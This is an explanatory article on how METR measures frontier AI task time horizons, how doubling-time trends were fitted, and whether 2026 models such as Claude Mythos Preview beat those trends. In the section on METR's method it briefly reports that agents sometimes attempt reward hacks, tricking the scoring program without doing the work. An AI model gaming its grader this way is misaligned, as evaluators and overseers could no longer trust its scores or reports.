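# Why frontier AI models are improving faster than time-horizon trends predicted: larger pretraining runs or better post-training

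## How models are trained and how their task time horizons are measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Current ones, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, are large language models, neural networks that read and write text and code and can operate software tools. Many people track their progress by time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the longest time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

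Since late 2025, some models have scored above that trend. Researchers disagree about whether the break is real and what caused it, and both disagreements depend on details of how developers build models and how METR tests them.

### From raw text to a working agent

A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights, starting with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and code, and software splits it into tokens, short chunks of characters that are often a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, chemistry and Python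 to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in.

This stage produces the base model, which has wide knowledge but only continues text. If it receives a question, it may well produce five more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

Post-training is all the training that happens after pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times without an example to copy, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Automatic checks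 cost little to run, so developers can use them on a huge number of tasks. Models that went through a lot of this kind of RL write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers call them reasoning models.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. Less than a year later, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning (RL) to improve their reasoning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

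A finished model's behavior still depends on how people run it. Users can often choose how much it reasons before answering, and more reasoning usually gives better answers at a higher price. For longer jobs, they also connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line or web browser, passes the results back to it and repeats this until the job ends. A model inside a scaffold is called an AI agent. The scaffold can affect scores. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular reasoning setting and scaffold.

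### What "scale" means

"Scaling up" pretraining can mean using more compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to train a bigger network, train on more tokens, or both. People also use the phrase for a run that gets more out of the same compute through cleaner data or a better network design, a gain usually called algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a year later finds improvements that halve the compute needed for any given result. It can now train an equally good model with 5 × 10^25 operations, or use 10^26 again and get a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 under the old methods. Researchers sometimes call that last figure "effective compute". The second 10^26 run has twice the effective compute of the first, though it uses the same number of operations. Someone speaking loosely might say the laboratory had "scaled pretraining"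 whether it had used more operations or only improved efficiency. An outsider can estimate the operations by counting chips and electricity, but has no comparable way to estimate the efficiency.

Post-training also uses compute, since in RL the model has to generate every attempt before a grader can score it. A figure for total training compute may therefore not show a shift between pretraining and post-training. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that recent gains had come "largely without the need for larger training runs". This describes the amount of compute, and leaves open how much of the gains came from RL and how much from more efficient pretraining.

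### Pretraining loss

Developers judge a base model by its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text that it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that really came at position *i*. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

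A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Giving a correct token a very low probability increases the loss sharply, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero.

For example, a test text might consist of the three tokens "salt", "and" and "pepper". With no preceding text, the model gives "salt" a probability of 0.02. It then gives "and" a probability of 0.5 after "salt", and "pepper" 0.9 after "salt and". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 0.69 and 0.11, and their average, 1.57, is the loss. If a better model doubled the probability of "salt" to 0.04 and left the others unchanged, its loss would be 1.34. Most of the loss typically comes from surprising words like "salt" here, and improvements often come from predicting them better.

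Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4.8 for the weaker model and 3.8 for the stronger. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among at each step. Because loss is logarithmic, small differences are larger than they look. A drop of 0.1 means that the model gives the right token about 10% more probability on average (geometric mean).

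Two loss figures are comparable only if they come from the same text, split into tokens the same way, because some texts are easier to predict than others and longer tokens are harder to predict. The loss also describes only the base model, and RL can make a model far better at finishing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. This makes the loss attractive to anyone who wants to isolate the contribution of pretraining, although how well it predicts what the finished model can do is disputed.

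### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, and within a few years the best models answer nearly all of them. Test makers then write a harder set, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, no existing benchmark had questions both easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). METR therefore combined several sets of tasks and put them all on one scale, the time a person needs to complete each task.

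The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files alone. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores the result of every task. Early in 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

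METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on each task. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only (for two people, the square root of the product of their times), which limits the effect of one very slow person. METR (2026) estimates that an ordinary average would make the tasks about 25% longer. The professionals also have no prior familiarity with the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and perhaps much less for someone who knows the project.

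When no human has completed a task, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long it would take a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that such tasks make up 29% of the current suite. The newest models are especially affected because their scores depend on the 31 longest tasks, and METR has human times for only five of these. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) judges that four out of five expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so the errors can be large.

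METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it on every task, currently six times each. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. When the scoring program gives a graded result, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, which are attempts that trick the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores of those attempts.

The result is a success rate for every task. Longer tasks have lower rates on the whole, and METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the length of a task, the curve is

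$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fitting procedure sets *h* and β for each model so that the curve best matches the observed results. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the success probability falls as tasks get longer.

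An example with invented numbers shows how it works. A model makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Task length for a human | Successes out of 30 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

In the table, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, so β is 1. The success rate is 50% at one hour, which is the 50% horizon, *h*. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter, so the horizon is 15 minutes, as the table shows. A model with the same 50% horizon and a β of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. It would succeed more often on tasks shorter than an hour and less often on longer ones. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found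 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

In OpenAI's own work, success rates also fall as tasks get longer. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, and 35% of those of four to eight hours.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also not the time for which an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, that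 the figures apply to software-type tasks and would differ widely in other fields. For computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen, METR has measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, results at one end can shift the other end. METR replaced the few failures of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

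METR calculates a margin of error for each horizon by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts, fits the curve again each time and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. That range has typically run from half to twice the estimate. It grows much wider once a model solves most of the longest tasks, because METR then has few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours on the 228-task suite as unreliable.

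### Doubling time

METR plots the horizon of each record-setting model against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. It fits the line through all the record-setters so that the result doesn't depend on any single model. The doubling time is the number of days the horizon takes to double along this line. For example, a rise from one hour to eight hours over 540 days is three doublings, or one every 180 days. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon multiplies by about 3.3 each year, and with a doubling time of four months, it multiplies by eight.

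A model is above trend when its horizon is longer than the extended trend line predicts for its release date. In the invented example, the line would predict 16 hours for a model released 180 days after the eight-hour record. A model that scored 24 hours would be ahead by a factor of 1.5, or about 105 days. That factor is well within the usual margin of error for one model, so a single high score is weak evidence of a break in the trend, and a run of them is better evidence.

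The slope of the trend is more certain than the individual time-horizon estimates. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's estimate rises together and the slope hardly changes. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a doubling does not necessarily represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

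### Combining benchmarks into one score

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of exam scoring, to find the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best reproduce all the known scores. A model need not have taken every benchmark, since the ones it shares with other models are enough to place it on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues borrowed from the same theory, but they took the difficulty of a task directly from human times, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from the AI results themselves. The ECI can therefore include benchmarks for which nobody has timed a human, but its unit has no everyday meaning. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change any prediction, so Epoch AI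 has to fix it by convention. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at exactly 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at exactly 150, with no margin of error on either, which suggests that these two models define the scale. Ten points on the ECI would then be half the distance between them. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

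### The two disputes

Whether recent models have beaten the trend depends partly on measurement. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the newest models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The answer also depends on which trend is used, because a line fitted to models since 2019 is much flatter than one fitted to models since 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, found that four different growth curves fit the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both the fast progress and the growing difficulty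 of measuring it.

The other dispute is over the cause. One view credits pretraining, through either more compute or better use of it. Another credits post-training, especially RL, which improves performance on exactly the kind of task that a program can score, and all of METR's original tasks are of that kind. A third view is that the main driver is AI that helps with the research itself. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's investigators, who spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, attributed about 80% of a recent speed-up there to the company's use of its own AI and ruled out extra compute as the source. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. But AI-assisted research can only raise a model's scores through better pretraining or better post-training, so adding up the three contributions as if they were separate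 counts some of the progress twice.

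## What the time-horizon trend predicted and what recent models scored

METR has published several doubling times, and the longest is more than twice the shortest. They differ in which models METR included in the fit and which tasks it tested them on. In January 2026, METR moved to its current suite of 228 tasks (version 1.1). It calculated doubling times for models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024, and compared them with the figures from the original 170 tasks (version 1.0). The table also shows 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them, and the newer figures converted into growth per year.

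| Models in the fit | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The "seven-month trend" usually means the line since 2019, although its doubling time of 196 days is closer to six and a half months. Version 1.1 was a weak test of this trend because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, so METR kept its old estimates for them and combined these with the new ones. News reports sometimes confuse the trend lines. For example, Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but that figure is close to the fit since 2023.

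If growth were a steady exponential, the estimated doubling time would be about the same whatever year the fit started from. METR's doubling times get shorter with each later start, which is consistent with faster progress. But a later start also leaves fewer models to fit. METR re-estimated only 14 models for version 1.1, 11 of them record-setters, and gave no confidence interval for the fit starting in 2024.

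The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. Between the two versions of METR's task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new suite an improvement overall. In a January 2026 post on the limits of the method, METR also reports a concern from Tom Cunningham, a staff member, that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the long tasks without measured human times are consistently too high or too low.

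### What METR measured

In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and called this an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The January suite raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the penalty had inflated the horizons of the strongest models in particular. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 is now about 4.9 hours. These revisions are small compared with the margin of error. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in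 January that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee pointed out that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

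| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

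The first four rows are the January 2026 estimates, made before the correction, and the last two were made after it. The intervals widen quickly, with the upper limit rising from less than twice the estimate for o3 to more than five times the estimate for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper limit, probably because its fitted curve is steeper, which narrows the range of plausible longer horizons.

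METR's figure for Mythos Preview may also be too low for the model Anthropic launched. METR tested an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before launch, which METR's Alexander Barry says seems to have been notably less capable than the April release. The checkpoint also predates the launch date in the table. Correcting for either difference would put Mythos Preview further above any given trend line.

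METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It says that its capacity is limited and that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. As of September 2026, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's page.

The 80% horizon more than tripled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while the 50% horizon rose by a third. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the usual ratio had been between a sixth and a quarter. For Mythos Preview, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter of its 16-hour 50% horizon. On the fitted curves, Opus 4.6 would complete about 81% of one-hour tasks and Mythos Preview about 94%.

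Part of Mythos Preview's large apparent gain in reliability over Opus 4.6 comes from how METR's curve handles Opus 4.6's few failures on easy tasks. According to METR, other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon. If Opus 4.6's true 80% horizon is more than two hours, Mythos Preview less than doubled it. METR notes that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, but its present suite can't measure a 99% horizon. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

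### Extending the lines to 2026

METR calculated the version 1.1 trends before Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out, so they can serve as predictions for both models. To extend a line, multiply the starting horizon by 2 raised to the number of doublings. From the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to the launch of Mythos Preview is 134 days. With a 196-day doubling time, the prediction is

$$4.9 \times 2^{134/196} = 4.9 \times 1.61 \approx 7.9 \text{ hours}$$

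The table does the same for the other doubling times, including 106 days (three and a half months), which lies between METR's two fits since 2024.

| Doubling time | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6 hours | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| 130 days | 7 hours | 10 hours | 42 hours |
| 106 days | 8 hours | 12 hours | 68 hours |
| 89 days | 9 hours | 14 hours | 112 hours |
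| METR's estimate | 12 hours | at least 16 hours | |

Both models score above every prediction, but the margin depends on the trend line. Mythos Preview scores twice what the 196-day line predicts, which puts it about 200 days ahead of schedule. It is only about 14%, or 18 days, ahead of the 89-day line, and METR's own staff say it makes little sense to care about differences of that size. All four predictions for Opus 4.6 fall inside its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, only the 196-day prediction falls outside the interval, at 7.9 hours, just below the lower limit of 8.5.

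The rise from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview in 134 days implies a doubling time of 78 days. The doubling time would be about 169 days if Mythos Preview's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and 38 days if it were at the top. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate.

The prediction depends on the starting model as much as on the doubling time. Opus 4.5 was already well above the long-run trend, so predictions that start from it include that earlier jump. If the trend starts instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, the 196-day doubling time predicts 4 hours for Mythos Preview 407 days later, and the 130-day one predicts 9. The 89-day doubling time predicts 24 hours, which would put Mythos Preview *below* trend unless its true horizon is well over the 16 hours that METR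 could vouch for.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, time horizons doubled about every 115 days, much faster than the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. METR also had more tasks in the range where these two models fall. The long-run trend was therefore probably out of date before the surprising results of 2026. People who say that Mythos Preview beat "the trend" by a wide margin are usually comparing it with the seven-month trend.

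METR originally extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 moves that date to August 2028 with the 196-day doubling time, or to February 2027 with the 89-day one.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later and scored 12 hours, and by early March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, though, because METR's tasks were by then almost too easy to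 tell the best models apart. Mythos Preview then passed 15 hours with more than eight months of the year left.

### Too few hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and none is longer than 30 hours. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, nearly all the evidence therefore comes from tasks shorter than the horizon, so METR has to extrapolate from the shape of the curve at those shorter lengths.

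This is also why the upper limits become so large when METR resamples its tasks. Suppose, in a simplified hypothetical case, that a model fails only two of the longest tasks. If each resample draws 228 tasks from the suite, with repeats allowed, about one in seven will include neither of the two. With no failures at the long end, the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite. METR's interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of results, so these resamples set the upper limit. David Rein of METR has described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

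The noise would matter less if errors were equally likely in both directions. METR's analysis of its modelling choices suggests that the published estimate for Opus 4.6 is more likely too high than too low, since most of the reasonable changes it tried brought the number down:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
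| Give every model the same slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

The same-slope version is probably the better method. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each version of the curve, and checked how well it predicted the model's results on the missing family. The version with one slope for all models predicted best, apparently because fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

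The correction for task length accounts for noise in the measured lengths. When measurements are noisy, the largest ones tend to be overestimates, so many of METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, and models that complete them get too much credit. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but METR considers the estimate very uncertain and can't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

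A handful of public tasks account for the drop in Opus 4.6's time horizon when only private tasks are counted. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of the four and 86% of the time on the other. METR considers the scores legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench ones. The RE-Bench tasks mostly involve optimizing something, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Leaving out the public tasks shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by almost five hours, whereas the change for most other models is 5 to 10%.

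At 7 hours 11 minutes, Opus 4.6 would sit exactly on the 130-day line. Some of these changes would also lower the starting figure for Opus 4.5, and a fair comparison has to apply them to both models, so this result doesn't show that the jump was an illusion. Errors also tend to affect neighboring models in the same direction, which makes comparisons between two models somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. There is strong evidence that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5, but only weak evidence that it was better by the published factor of 2.4. METR's analysis dates from March and does not cover Mythos Preview.

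METR had already said in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that contractors had finished most of the tasks in the original calculation in eight hours or less. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to build and to time. They are also less representative of real work, because every task in METR's suite is self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. None of the tasks involve back-and-forth with a human, so METR can't say whether a model with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback.

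### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new evaluation of public models, emphasizing abilities relevant to AI research and development. The evaluation still uses the time horizon but no longer relies on it alone. It adds a second modelling method (MCI), diagnostics for the time-horizon fits, and robustness checks.

Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, so METR can measure time horizons that were too long for version 1.1. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new plot.

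The new open-ended tasks address a different weakness. Automatic scoring may make the models look better than they are. In earlier work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole than when a program scored it. They also did worse on messier tasks. According to METR's January post, it is hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance, because developers also train models on automatically graded tasks and the benchmark has to be more realistic than those.

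For the new judgment tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another test, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests, said the models' weakness on open-ended work was no surprise, and called for much more work of this kind.

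These results are hard to convert into hours. If a model produces no useful evaluations, METR can't tell whether one in ten or one in a thousand of a slightly better model's evaluations would be useful. So the judgment tasks limit what anyone can infer from a long time horizon, but they don't show whether the horizon is on trend.

Companies' own records also avoid the ceiling, because staff keep giving agents work that the agents can't yet do. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, double the March figure. A 50% horizon on that work would be around two or three hours, far below METR's figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and sceptics such as Naam treat the gap as a reason to distrust the METR trend altogether. But the two sets of tasks differ in kind, and METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates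 concern work inside its own research. The two horizons can therefore be very different even if they grow at the same rate.

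## Whether capability growth has sped up

One claim is that AI progress sped up during 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. A newer claim is that it sped up again around the launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Researchers can say much more about 2024 because they have far more models to compare from before and after it.

### The change in 2024

Several growth curves fit METR's time horizons equally well, and a more flexible curve fits past data better almost automatically, so a good fit can't establish whether growth has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares curves by how well they predict scores not used to fit them.

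Epoch AI used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models.

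In the test, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to only the earliest models, which for the ECI meant models up to June 2024. It then predicted the scores of later models and measured the typical error over the next six months. It added one data point and repeated the procedure until it had used all the data. To see whether the ranking of the curves was due to chance, it also dropped individual data points and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

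Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The pair of lines implies a single speed-up, with progress becoming steady again at the faster rate once the best models were all reasoning models.

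WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not trained them for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to show a break in the trend.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change. The best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizon 40% faster in October 2024. A selection of the models that held the ECI record shows the shape of the change:

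| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

The record hardly moved for a year, rose 15 points between April and December 2024, and then climbed at about 13 points a year. This looks more like a jump followed by steady growth than constant acceleration. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.2, five points below the reasoning model o1. The April 2024 start fits less well with reasoning models having caused the jump, because OpenAI didn't preview o1 until five months later. But the date may be imprecise, since scores from that period have margins of error of around ten points.

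The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

The evidence for a second speed-up comes mainly from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on each new model's abilities and risks. The Mythos Preview card introduced a test for a change in Anthropic's own rate of progress. Anthropic places about 300 models on the AECI scale using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It takes each Claude model at its best setting and keeps only those that set a new company record. It then picks one of these models as a breakpoint, fits separate straight lines to the scores before and after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change.

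Anthropic ran the test with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

The earlier slope is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from the later line. That line covers three models over 134 days in the first case, but only two models over 61 days in the second. Suppose that progress followed a straight line of slope *s*, and that one new model then landed *J* points above it, a time Δ*t* after the breakpoint. The later slope is then (*s*Δ*t* + *J*)/Δ*t*, and the ratio is

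$$\text{ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{s\,\Delta t}$$

The jump *J* is a fixed size, so the ratio grows without limit as the breakpoint gets closer to the new model. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old line. With those figures, the same jump gives very different ratios:

| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|
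| 61 days (break at Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 134 days (break at Opus 4.5) | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |

These ratios differ somewhat from Anthropic's published ones because Anthropic recalculates the scale for each card and fits lines to all the points, but the pattern is the same. A ratio of 4.28 mostly reflects how recently Opus 4.6 came out.

A short later line also magnifies errors. With only two models 61 days apart, an error of one point in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. Anthropic's later cards give margins of roughly four points either way. If Mythos Preview's true score were four points lower, the ratio of 4.28 would fall to about 2.8 and the ratio of 1.86 to about 1.2. Neighboring models probably share some of the error, which would make the uncertainty smaller than this. But Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks,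 and most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

The ratio hardly features in the cards that followed, since only a record-setting model can change it. The comparison with the old trend line continued:

| Model | AECI | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 (reduced set) | On the old line |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 (reduced set) | On the old line, ratios unchanged |
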